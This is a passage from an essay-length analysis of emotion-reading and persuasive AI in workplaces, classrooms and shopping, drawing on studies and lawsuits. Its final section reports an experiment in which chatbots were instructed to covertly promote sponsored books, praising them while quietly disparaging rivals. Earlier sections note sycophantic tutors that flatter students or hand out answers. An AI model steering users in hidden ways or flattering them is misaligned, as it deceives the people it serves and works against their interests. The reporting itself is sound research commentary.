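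The model also shows a weakness of disclosure as a remedy. If Budapest Bank had announced that it called angry customers back first, it would have answered much of the authority's complaint, but it would also have taught customers to shout. Agents would have had to take the abuse, and in a call centre that scores the customer's mood, they would have been marked down for it as well. A company could avoid this by ranking callers on facts they cannot change by acting angry, such as how many days they have gone without a service or how often they have already called. Grace's customer, who had waited nine days and called twice before, would have ranked near the top without raising his voice.

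## Managers who use AI to read and address their staff

Most office workers leave a written record of their day in chat channels, emails and staff surveys. Software sold for "employee listening" uses that record to score how a team feels. If the score falls, a manager can ask a language model to draft an encouraging message. Either tool can help a busy manager look after people, but a manager who uses both can also monitor and reassure a team without thinking about anyone in it.

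### From chat messages to a team's mood

A typical listening tool collects messages from a workplace chat service such as Slack, labels each one and averages the labels by team and week. Early tools looked for keywords and emoji. One called Vibe did this in Slack and reported in real time whether a team was happy, irritated, stressed, disappointed or disapproving, according to NewtonX's *Can Corporate Surveillance Solve Employee Happiness?*. Language models can take whole sentences into account, and they sort free-text survey answers into themes that analysts used to tally by hand. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, says in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that the models can also estimate how strongly employees feel about an issue and what those employees intend to do.

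A manager can learn little from a team's average mood score about why it changed. Suppose a team of eight sends 200 messages in a normal week, and the software labels 80 positive, 100 neutral and 20 negative. The mood score is the positives minus the negatives, divided by the total, which gives 0.30. The next week the score is 0.14. The manager blames the new rota, but the score fell because two cheerful colleagues went on leave. They usually send 40 of the positive messages and 20 of the neutral ones, and the other six people wrote what they always write.

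Even when the mood really has changed, the score doesn't show whether the cause was workload, a manager or a reorganisation. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, makes this point in *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) and advises employers to ask people directly as well. Anna Tavis of New York University has less faith in surveys, which she calls noisy snapshots of opinion, and expects data from communication systems to replace much of what they do.

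In 2018, the law professor Frank Partnoy described in *The Atlantic* how the software company KeenCorp analysed old emails between executives at Enron, the bankrupt energy company. KeenCorp's measure of morale dropped sharply on 28 June 1999, more than two years before Enron collapsed. KeenCorp could not explain the drop, but Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, recognised the date. The board had met that day to discuss LJM, a partnership Fastow ran that later helped hide Enron's losses. KeenCorp chose a company whose fate it already knew, so the example doesn't show how often such a drop is a false alarm.

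Even when employers ask their staff, they often do little with the answers, and more sensitive software would not fix that. Green cites research by the survey company Perceptyx in which 71 per cent of employees said their organisation shared survey results, but only 51 per cent said improvements followed.

Some researchers have moved from analyzing text to analyzing faces. *WELD* (2025) describes a project that used existing security equipment to track facial expressions in one workplace over several years. This avoids the tedium of surveys and their reliance on faulty memories, but employees can't choose to skip a question, as they could on a survey.

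### What workers think of it

That loss of choice troubled the workers interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023). The researchers spoke to 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Six knew that their employers used emotion AI, and three of them worked in customer service. The other nine did not know of any, so the researchers asked them to imagine that monitoring they were already under, such as security cameras, could also detect their moods.

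A social worker didn't mind staff surveys, because she could choose what to answer, but she did not want software analysing her writing or her body's reactions. A teacher thought that even her happiness at work was nobody else's business. A customer service representative described being prompted to smile more when the software rated her as not "perky" enough. Workers also faked feelings to keep their real ones private, using the emotional labour their jobs already required as a defence against the software. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, and nine of them were about an imagined system.

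*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, reported a larger survey in 2023. It covered a sample of 289 people chosen to represent the American population, and 106 more from groups that the researchers thought more likely to suffer harm, such as people living with mental illness. Nazanin Andalibi, who worked on both studies, gives the results in The Conversation. Some participants hoped for better support or safety, but 32 per cent saw no benefit to themselves. Fifty-one per cent worried about privacy, and 36 per cent feared that employers would accept wrong inferences without question. One participant expected to get less done because of the energy spent "masking even when alone in my office". If many employees hid their emotions in this way, the software would mostly measure how well they hid them.

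These answers mix experience with expectation. Better evidence on stress comes from research on electronic monitoring in general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples and found that monitoring did not improve performance on average and was associated with slightly higher stress (a correlation of about 0.1). In experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek told some participants that an AI was monitoring them and others that a person was. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of those told it was an AI criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7 per cent of those told it was a person. People minded AI monitoring less when they believed its purpose was to help them improve.

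Nobody knows how many workers face emotion AI. The Conversation reports that more than half of large American employers use it, but names no source. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that half of US employers would use it by 2024 to monitor mental wellbeing. That estimate comes from a 2021 Gartner report in the firm's "Maverick" series, which is for deliberately unconventional ideas. The Conversation's figure may come from that report or from a 2018 Gartner survey, summarised by EBSCO, in which more than half of 239 large corporations used some "nontraditional" kind of monitoring. Neither supports the claim, because the report gives a forecast and the survey covers a much wider category than emotion AI.

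### The lawsuit against Meta

Workers in these studies feared that an employer would use what it learned to decide who keeps a job. A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes a closely related allegation, about productivity rather than mood. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In July, 26 of the employees losing their jobs sued anonymously in federal court in California.

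The 26 employees suing Meta allege that it used AI-assisted systems to score and rank staff for the layoffs. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the complaint describes productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email, along with dashboards of how much each person used AI. The employees, all of whom had taken protected medical or family leave, say the systems kept running while they were away, which lowered their scores. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that their lawyers also argue the method hit women harder, since women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

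Meta denies this. Linh Doan, one of its human resources directors, said in a formal declaration that business leaders made the selections using neutral criteria such as job level, location and past performance ratings, and that AI did not select anyone. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the complaint also mentions AI-assisted performance reviews, and a leader who relies on a rating may not know whether AI contributed to it.

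Judge William Orrick refused in July to pause the layoffs while the dispute goes to arbitration. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but did not find that the employees were likely to win, and he held that money could later make up for most of their losses. He wanted more information about four employees whose visas depended on their jobs. The ruling did not settle whether AI influenced any of the layoff selections, and Starr still treats the claims as allegations in *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, a lawyer's commentary from September.

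Meta also openly logged employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models, and promised to use the data for nothing else. After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because sensitive data had become visible across the company, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

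In Human Resources Director, Granger distinguishes listening, which he describes as disclosed, aggregated and free of penalties, from monitoring, which is often secret and punitive. He works for a company that sells listening software, but the standard is reasonable. Its weakness is that it depends on how the employer behaves later. Meta disclosed the keystroke programme and limited its purpose, yet the data still reached people who should not have seen it. A company could also keep its promise about mood scores for years, then break it when it needs to cut costs.

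### When AI writes the manager's reply

A manager who learns that a team is unhappy can have a language model write a warm message in seconds. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman tested how employees judge such messages in a 2025 study of 1,158 full-time American professionals. According to Dolan's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (2025), each participant saw one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The scenarios differed in whether the participant or a supervisor had sent the email and in how much of it AI had written, and some showed the prompt. The table combines Dolan's figures for supervisors with those in the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*.

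| Share of participants who thought | Little AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% (prompt not shown) |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| the message was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

Participants did not think heavy AI use made the email less effective, and most said they were comfortable with it. They also judged their own use of AI more leniently than a supervisor's. But many were bothered by the lack of effort, which also leads people to value automated sympathy less.

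Cardon and Coman highlighted the AI-written sentences for their participants, but nobody does this in real offices. Participants in earlier research had struggled to tell AI text from human text, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*. The study therefore measured the penalty for AI use that employees know about, and the penalty may be small when they don't know. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people form overly positive impressions of others from written messages even though AI use is widespread. In an earlier study of 887 working adults, Coman and Cardon's *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing* found that people generally liked AI-generated messages, whether or not the AI use was disclosed.

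Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, according to the summary in *LLM or Human?* (2026). This gives managers a reason not to disclose it. If most don't, employees may come to doubt every kind email, including those a manager took care to write. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses 1,250 interview transcripts, argues that colleagues judge one another's competence and commitment partly from how they write, and that AI makes this evidence less reliable.

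A manager can use AI to draft a message without manipulating anyone. One who has noticed someone's effort but struggles to write may need help saying so. But if a dashboard shows that staff mood has fallen and the manager sends a warm AI-generated message to raise the score, Klenk would call that manipulation, because the manager chose the words for their effect without caring whether they gave staff any reason to feel better.

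### Whether people obey an AI boss

Some designs put the AI in the manager's place. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) explored "Manager Clone Agents", AI stand-ins for a particular manager. Participants would accept these agents for quick answers or relaying simple information, but resisted using them to replace the manager. One manager worried that staff would feel "they're just being offloaded".

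In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott found in 2023 that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. In a 2021 field experiment at a financial company, Siliang Tong and colleagues found that employees performed better with AI-generated feedback than with feedback from human managers, but telling them that AI had produced it reduced the gain. The feedback system predates modern language models, so either effect may now be larger or smaller.

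Both results suggest that AI has less authority when people know it is AI. This gives employees some protection, but they lose it when a human manager signs an instruction that AI wrote. An employer who wants compliance therefore has an incentive to keep the manager's name on the message.

### Prompts that kept Uber drivers working

Uber used software to influence its drivers well before chatbots could write to them. The company treated drivers as independent contractors, so it could not order them to work. Noam Scheiber of the *New York Times* reported in 2017 how it used psychology instead. When a driver tried to log off, the app might show a message that she was only $10 short of earning $330, next to a prominent button to keep driving. The app also offered the next passenger before the current trip ended. Some male managers texted drivers under women's names because the mostly male drivers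 responded better. Uber replied that any driver could stop by tapping a button.

Using fake female personas was outright deception. The $330 message was true, but it was designed to make the driver care about a figure that meant nothing to her. It would have worked as well on an exhausted driver as on a fresh one. If the app had shown her that fares would be high for the next hour, she would have had a reason to consider driving longer.

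Scheiber also reported an experiment at Uber's rival Lyft. Drivers shifted more of their hours to busy periods when the company told them how much they were losing by working at quiet times than when it told them how much they could gain. Lyft decided not to use the more effective message.

Later research helps to explain why such prompts could work. In a 2023 analysis of data from a ride-hailing company, Gad Allon, Maxime Cohen and Park Sinchaisri found that drivers tended to stop as they approached an income goal, but were more likely to continue the longer they had already worked. An app that gives drivers a new goal as they log off could therefore keep them working, though the researchers did not test Uber's messages. Lindsey Cameron, in a seven-year study of ride-hailing published in 2024, found that constantly making small choices, such as whether to accept a trip, gave drivers a real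 sense of control even though the platform had set the options. Veena Dubal reported in 2023 that drivers compared their unpredictable pay to gambling. None of these studies measured how many extra hours the prompts produced, and Uber would have to publish its own experiments to settle that.

### Burnout alerts and quiet colleagues

The best argument for these tools is that managers already miss a great deal. People close to burnout often hide it, and remote work makes that easier. In Brodsky's *The workplace learns to feel*, published by IBM, the computer scientist Aniket Bera describes software that could detect signs of exhaustion across several teams and alert a manager before the problem spreads. Nick Haber of Stanford is testing AI agents in Slack conversations that point out when the group has ignored someone's message. Such tools might alert managers to concerns that quiet employees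 never raise and surveys would miss.

These are the hopes of people building the systems, and the article gives no data on whether burnout fell or quiet colleagues gained influence. The two ideas also carry different risks. Haber's agent doesn't need to infer private feelings, because it can work from what everyone in the channel can see, such as an unanswered question. A colleague can also correct it on the spot.

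A burnout alert is riskier because the person who receives it may also decide on promotions and layoffs. A manager who learns that an employee is exhausted can lighten her workload or quietly give an important project to someone else. Either may seem sensible to the manager, and the employee may never find out why she lost the project. The alert may often be wrong, because posture and expression reveal feelings poorly, and then she loses the project for no good reason. One participant in the survey that Andalibi describes in The Conversation called consent to such systems "largely illusory", because employers already have so much control.

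Reporting only team averages helps protect employees' privacy. Participants in *Towards Smart Workplaces* (2025) wanted shared systems to give only general information about mood, partly because they worried about what their leaders could see. But in a team of four, people can still guess who had a bad week. A stronger safeguard would be to send an alert about exhaustion to the employee first and let her decide whether her manager sees it.

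## Classrooms and tutors that respond to students' emotions

A teacher with 50 pupils often can't tell which of them are confused. Software that could detect confusion might report the pupil to an adult or explain the lesson to her again. Since about 2018, Chinese schools have tried systems that report pupils, mostly using cameras. Researchers in the United States had already built a tutoring program that changed its teaching when a student seemed bored or confused, and language models have revived that idea.

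### Scoring attention in Chinese schools

In March 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School switched on cameras in some tenth-grade classrooms. Software from the surveillance company Hikvision sorted each face into one of seven categories, such as anger, sadness or "neutral", and kept a running score for every student and class, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Must Reads*. If a score reached a set level, the system alerted the teacher, who was supposed to talk to the student. Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* reports that the system also logged behaviours such as raising a hand or lying on the desk. A screen on the classroom wall showed students their scores, and one in the hallway ranked the classes.

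A rival system from the company Hanwang ran in seven schools. It photographed the class once a second and labelled each pupil as listening, answering, writing, interacting with others or sleeping. Teachers and parents could see a weekly score in an app. One boy's report said that he had spent 94.08 per cent of his class time focusing and had answered one question in English. That figure was too precise, because the camera could record that he faced the board but not whether he followed the lesson. Faces are also a poor guide to feelings.

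Students soon changed how they behaved in front of the cameras. In Hangzhou they looked straight ahead even when the lecture was dull. "Even though you're a good student, you may not have a good expression," said Zhu Juntao, who was 17. Another student told Sixth Tone that his classmates no longer dared to yawn in lessons and slept through the breaks instead. At a school in Chifeng that used Hanwang's system, students unplugged the cameras before their final exams. Reporters spoke to only a few students, so nobody knows how many behaved this way.

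The Hangzhou school had not asked students or parents for consent, and it paused the cameras after about two months because enough parents complained. Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing had not told its students about Hanwang's system. One of them, aged 16, found out when he recognised his school's uniform in a photo on social media. The principal thought the system "not very useful" because teachers can already see when a pupil is asleep. He had let Hanwang experiment there because the company's manager was a former pupil and the school paid nothing.

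A primary school in Jinhua tried BrainCo headbands, which used electrodes to measure electrical activity in the brain. Software turned the signal into an attention level, and coloured lights on the headband could show teachers and parents who was focused, according to China Daily (2019). Children wore the headbands for half an hour, twice a week. The school said concentration improved. But a teacher quoted in The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils' brainwaves* said pupils concentrated more because the data went to the teacher. If so, they improved because they were being watched, and a headband that measured nothing might have worked as well.

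The school stopped using the headbands in autumn 2019, after international press coverage. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* reports that parents asked it to because they were concerned about privacy and the children's wellbeing. In another South China Morning Post article, an unnamed education official said that parents and teachers had been positive. Some pupils credited the headbands with near-perfect marks, while one said "it felt like they were controlling us", as Sixth Tone reported.

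Classroom monitoring continued after these setbacks. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, reported that some classrooms were still using brain-sensing headbands. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* cites a white paper from the technology company Alibaba Cloud that praises a primary school in Chengdu for recording pupils' expressions and one in Beijing for analysing pupils' emotional states. ChinaTalk warns that such descriptions contain a lot of propaganda. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies, calls for software that analyses teaching behaviour and builds profiles of students.

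Several universities now count how many students have their heads up in class, which is cruder than scoring emotions. A screenshot from Nanjing University that spread online in November 2026 showed that 95 of 159 expected students had attended a lecture, 70 of them late, with a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 per cent, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). A lecture can therefore score highly on this measure even when two fifths of the class is absent.

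The university was upgrading 113 classrooms, and its tender had asked for face recognition and counts of raised heads. Wang (2026) reports in *Nanjing University Responds to "Smart Classroom" Controversy* that it responded within days. It said the screenshot came from a different campus in May, denied that attendance affected grades, and said the system did not recognise faces without authorisation. It also announced that it no longer counted raised heads. Other universities have similar systems, and one claims that attendance rose by 16 per cent and attention by 14 per cent, according to He Tao (2026) in *University Classrooms Don't Need Surveillance to Get Heads Up*. If cameras measured attention, the 14 per cent rise may show only that more students looked up.

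Lecturers have changed their behaviour too. Han Yanyan, who teaches in southern China, used to open new courses with a joke. In Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026), she describes dropping the jokes, keeping to the textbook and repeatedly telling students to look at her. She relaxed after some months, once she saw that no colleague had got into trouble over the data. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how measuring attention can make a lesson duller even as the attention score rises.

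### AutoTutor and the value of confusion

AutoTutor taught by conversation. It asked a question that took a few sentences to answer, compared the student's reply with a model answer, and gave hints until the student had supplied the missing parts. Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues then built a version that looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation and in the student's posture and face. According to The Hechinger Report, it might tell a bored student that the material was dull and offer to help them through it. A confused student might read, "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it."

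In an experiment published in 2010, 84 students had two half-hour lessons on computer basics, either with the original tutor or with the one that responded to emotion. Students who began with little knowledge learned more from the responsive tutor, especially on questions requiring deeper understanding, but only in the second lesson. Students who began with more knowledge did not benefit. Perhaps reassurance helps people who are struggling and delays the rest. The comparison was well designed because both groups had a tutor and only one tutor responded to emotion. But only some students in a small laboratory sample benefited, so the experiment needed repeating on a larger scale.

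A tutor can respond to a student's feeling without trying to remove it. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of such tutors, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues point out that mastering a hard problem can bring delight or pride, which students may miss if the tutor steps in too early. In 2014, D'Mello, Graesser and two colleagues tested whether confusion helps students learn. Two animated characters gave students contradictory opinions about scientific studies and asked which was right. Students who were confused by the contradictions later did substantially better on tests, but the contradictions made no difference to the other students. A tutor that tried to soothe every sign of confusion would have taught the confused students less.

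### What language-model tutors have added

AutoTutor's designers had to script its sympathetic replies, but a tutor built on a language model can produce one for almost anything a student types. Evidence that these replies help students learn has lagged behind this ability. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) reports that large-scale evidence on the emotional effects of such tutors is scarce because most studies still track only cognitive measures.

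Much of the new research evaluates the tutor's replies rather than the student's progress. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) added information about students' facial expressions to tutors built on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Human raters found no consistent loss of teaching quality and sometimes preferred these tutors, but their ratings cannot show whether students understood more.

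*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) comes closer to measuring learning. It examined what happened after a confused student received a reply that offered encouragement or acknowledged the difficulty. Such language had no detectable link with whether the student showed understanding in the next turn or was confused again. The paper cautions that kindness might still help over a period longer than one turn, for instance by keeping a student from giving up.

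In a trial in British classrooms, human tutors checked messages from Google's LearnLM model before pupils saw them. Pupils who had LearnLM's help later solved 66.2 per cent of problems on a new topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had human tutors alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors often had to step in when the model kept questioning pupils who had lost patience. Because the tutors supplied some of the emotional judgement, the result doesn't show how well the model would handle a frustrated child by itself.

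None of these studies repeats AutoTutor's comparison, which tested how much students learned from the same tutor with and without responses to their emotions. That old result, which concerned beginners, remains the best experimental support for emotionally responsive tutoring until someone runs the comparison with a current model and enough students.

### Rewarding time, satisfaction or learning

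Suppose a 12-year-old called Maya adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. Her typing shows that she is fed up. A tutor trained to maximise her ratings would score well by praising her effort and giving her the answer. One trained to maximise the time she spends using it might offer her a badge and easier sums. One trained to improve what she can do alone next week might ask whether two fifths is more or less than a half, which may annoy her but could help her notice that her total is smaller than one of the numbers she added.

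All three tutors could read her mood equally well. Ratings and minutes of use reach the company immediately and take almost no effort to collect, while a test next week takes planning and some pupils won't sit it. A company can therefore train its tutor on ratings or minutes even if it wants children to learn.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbot help with maths practice affected learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent. But when the students then sat an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it, and they did not realise it had set them back. The hints largely prevented this harm. The ordinary chatbot gave students answers when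 they asked, though nobody had rewarded it for pleasing them. A tutor trained on student satisfaction could easily learn to do the same.

Other studies find a gap between what students like and what they learn. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which students revised a piece of writing after getting either AI feedback or a general instruction to revise. Students rated the AI feedback 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the instruction, but the revisions made with it were only 0.19 standard deviations better. Part of this gap comes from the comparison, because specific comments will seem more useful than a general instruction. Still, a developer who relied on the ratings would greatly overestimate the improvement. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students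 were more satisfied and motivated with AI feedback than with educators' feedback, but learned about the same amount.

By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that the AI raised learning without any detectable change in engagement or satisfaction. The estimates for both were slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. A university that judged the tool only by course evaluations would have seen no reason to keep it.

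Training AI for approval tends to make it flatter users, which is a particular problem in a tutor because students arrive with mistaken ideas. *Check My Work?* (2025) used simulated students and found that mentioning a wrong answer when asking for help lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points, while mentioning the right answer raised it by a similar amount. The students who most needed correcting would therefore have got the worst help. The experiment involved no real pupils, and the effect was smaller in more capable models. Models have also improved since. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which people working on problems with a highly sycophantic system relied more on bad advice, often without noticing.

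Learning apps were designed to increase engagement well before they had language-model tutors. The language app Duolingo counts a user's "streak" of consecutive days and sends reminders, some of them designed to make people feel guilty for stopping. In 2020 its researchers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described an algorithm for choosing which reminder to send. Its target was whether the user completed a lesson within two hours, and did not include how much the user learned. The algorithm raised the number of daily users by 0.5 per cent and the retention of new users by 2 per cent.

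More practice usually means more learning, so a reminder may well help someone who meant to study and forgot. But users interviewed for *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) described people cheating to keep a streak going, and one wanted the app to reward learning a language instead of collecting points. The interviews can't show how common this is. There is very little public evidence on whether streaks or guilt messages improve learning, although a company with millions of users could easily test it.

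### Pupils who cannot leave

A school has an advantage over a bank selling insurance because it broadly shares a goal with its pupils. The Hangzhou cameras served the narrower goal of making a class look attentive. AutoTutor's designers judged their program by what students had learned. Duolingo's reminders help a learner who wants to practise, but they benefit the company even when she doesn't want to.

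Telling pupils about the monitoring doesn't make it harmless. Niulanshan was plainly wrong to hide its system, but Hangzhou's students knew what the cameras did, so they forced themselves to look alert. The wall display gave them no reason to care about the lesson, and it would have put the same pressure on a student who already knew the material. Maya's tutor, by contrast, gives her something to think about when it asks whether two fifths is more than a half.

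It is harder to insist that a tutor persuade only with reasons when the student is a child. An adult might fairly object to AutoTutor's "I am sure you will get it", which is not an argument and which the program had no basis for saying. Teachers say such things to struggling ten-year-olds every day, and few people mind, because a child who gives up never reaches the explanation. Children need some encouragement that bypasses argument, provided the person or company offering it wants them to learn. Their openness to encouragement also makes them easier to exploit. An adult may laugh at a cartoon owl that looks sad about a missed Spanish lesson, but a seven-year-old may believe she has hurt it. Explaining the technique to her would not help much if she is too young to understand why a company wants her to come back the next day.

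A student can't easily refuse, either. School is compulsory, and the adults who would consent for her may also be the ones who receive her score. Chinese law treats face data as sensitive and requires separate consent, as China's official platform for rebutting education rumours explains in *Do "Smart Classrooms" Invade Students' Privacy?* (2026). But even an adult student may hesitate to refuse the university that grades her. The European Union goes further and bans most emotion inference in education.

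Mistakes are also easier to correct in tutoring than in classroom monitoring. If tutoring software wrongly classifies a pupil as confused, she gets a hint she didn't need and can say so. When a camera system wrongly flags her as distracted, her parents may be told, and she can't prove what she was thinking. She could show that she was listening by answering a question about the lesson, but her teacher could have checked that way without a camera.

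## A shopping assistant told to promote sponsored products

Unlike a pupil in school, a shopper can leave an online shop whenever she likes, but this only protects her if she notices that someone is steering her. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how strongly a chatbot could steer people towards particular products and how many of them would notice. They gave ordinary chatbots written instructions, as any retailer could, rather than training a model to sell.

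### Five ways to sell a book

The researchers, all at Princeton University, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive free, from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, although no publisher had paid. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

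The researchers preregistered two experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The first, in January 2026, had three groups. One used an ordinary search page that put unlabelled sponsored books at the top of the results. The second asked a chatbot for suggestions and saw five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's description of each. The third saw the same layout, but the chatbot wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to make the sponsored book "significantly more attractive" than the rest and never to mention the sponsorship.

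The second experiment, in February, kept the instruction to persuade and added two conditions. In one, the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a label. In the other, the chatbot kept the sponsorship secret, as it had in January, but now had to persuade without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

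Software randomly assigned each chatbot user one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek's v3.2. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% |
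| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade shoppers mattered far more. Out of 1,000 shoppers, 268 would choose a sponsored book if the chatbot only listed it first, and 612 would if the chatbot promoted it, so the instruction would change the choices of at least 344 people.

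Only 223 of those 1,000 shoppers would report noticing any bias. Even if all 223 chose a sponsored book, another 389 would choose one without noticing any bias. Some of the 223 would probably be suspicious by nature, since about one in nine people reported bias on the search page too, and their guesses about which books it favoured were little better than chance.

The paper's main measure of detection, "detection accuracy", was 17.9 per cent in the persuasion condition. This is an average score, not the share of people who noticed bias. Participants who reported bias picked out the books they thought the chatbot had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those picks that were sponsored. Everyone who noticed nothing scored zero. If eight of ten shoppers noticed nothing, one named a single book correctly, and one named two books and got one right, their scores would be eight zeros,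 100 and 50. The average would be 15 per cent, although 20 per cent of them noticed something. In the experiment, people who noticed bias scored 80.1 per cent on average, so the overall figure is low because most people noticed nothing.

### Faint praise for the competition

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers listed eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three language models then checked every description from the three persuasion conditions for each tactic, and a tactic counted as present only if all three models agreed.

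In the January persuasion condition, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often. This is cognitive empathy used to make a sale, because the chatbot draws on what the reader says she loves to recommend a book that software picked at random. The chatbots rarely told outright falsehoods, such as an inflated rating.

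The chatbots also made unsponsored books sound worse. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Suppose a reader asks for a novel set in the Second World War. The chatbot might call the sponsored book a breathtaking story that is perfect for someone who loves family sagas, the second book well written though slow in places, and the third a novel about a French village. Every word may be true, so the reader could check each claim and still miss the manipulation, which lies in the difference between the descriptions.

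Salvi and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through particular intermediate steps. Caveats about rival books were the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice. If a chatbot attached caveats to every unsponsored book and never to the sponsored one, the shopper was 20.9 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if the chatbot treated all the books alike. Flat descriptions of rivals came next, at 18.9 points, followed by appeals to the shopper's tastes, at 11.8. Superlatives did not predict shoppers' choices, probably because the chatbots used them so consistently that there was little variation to analyse.

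These figures are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but each chatbot chose its own tactics during the conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a cosy mystery, and the sponsored book is the only cosy mystery of the five. The chatbot can honestly add caveats about the other four, and the reader would have picked the sponsored book anyway. In the analysis, that choice would still count partly as an effect of the caveats. To isolate their effect, the researchers would have to forbid caveats in a random half of the conversations.

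In the concealed condition, where the chatbots had to be discreet, they relied much less on flat descriptions and appeals to taste, and fewer people chose sponsored books. That fits the idea that these tactics work, but the instruction to be discreet also changed many other things about the descriptions.

### What a label does and doesn't tell a shopper

Warnings and labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but they did not clearly work here. More than half of shoppers who saw both still chose a sponsored book, a share 5.7 percentage points lower than among shoppers who saw neither. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of 15 points to a rise of nearly four, so the study doesn't show that labels are useless. The comparison is also slightly less secure because the two groups took part a few weeks apart.

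More surprisingly, only 39.9 per cent of the people who saw the labels reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the advice they were getting. The wording of the survey question may also be responsible, because someone asked whether they had noticed any "bias" could reasonably answer no after seeing an openly labelled promotion.

The label also left out the most useful information, which was that the chatbot was making the other four books sound worse to promote the labeled one. Few retailers would be willing to disclose that. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with labels as without, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

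Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors inspect a chatbot's instructions, or restricting the tactics it may use. Shoppers may also be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that a short request for the options in a table sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. A table makes it harder to praise one product at length while giving another a single dull line. But shoppers have to know about the problem to think of asking for a table.

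### Whether anyone was harmed

There is a good case that the shoppers came to little harm. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take $1 instead. In the persuasion condition, 37.6 per cent kept the book, compared with 33.1 per cent of those who used the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. The five books on the screen were the catalogue's closest matches to the request, and the sponsored one was as likely as any other to be a good choice.

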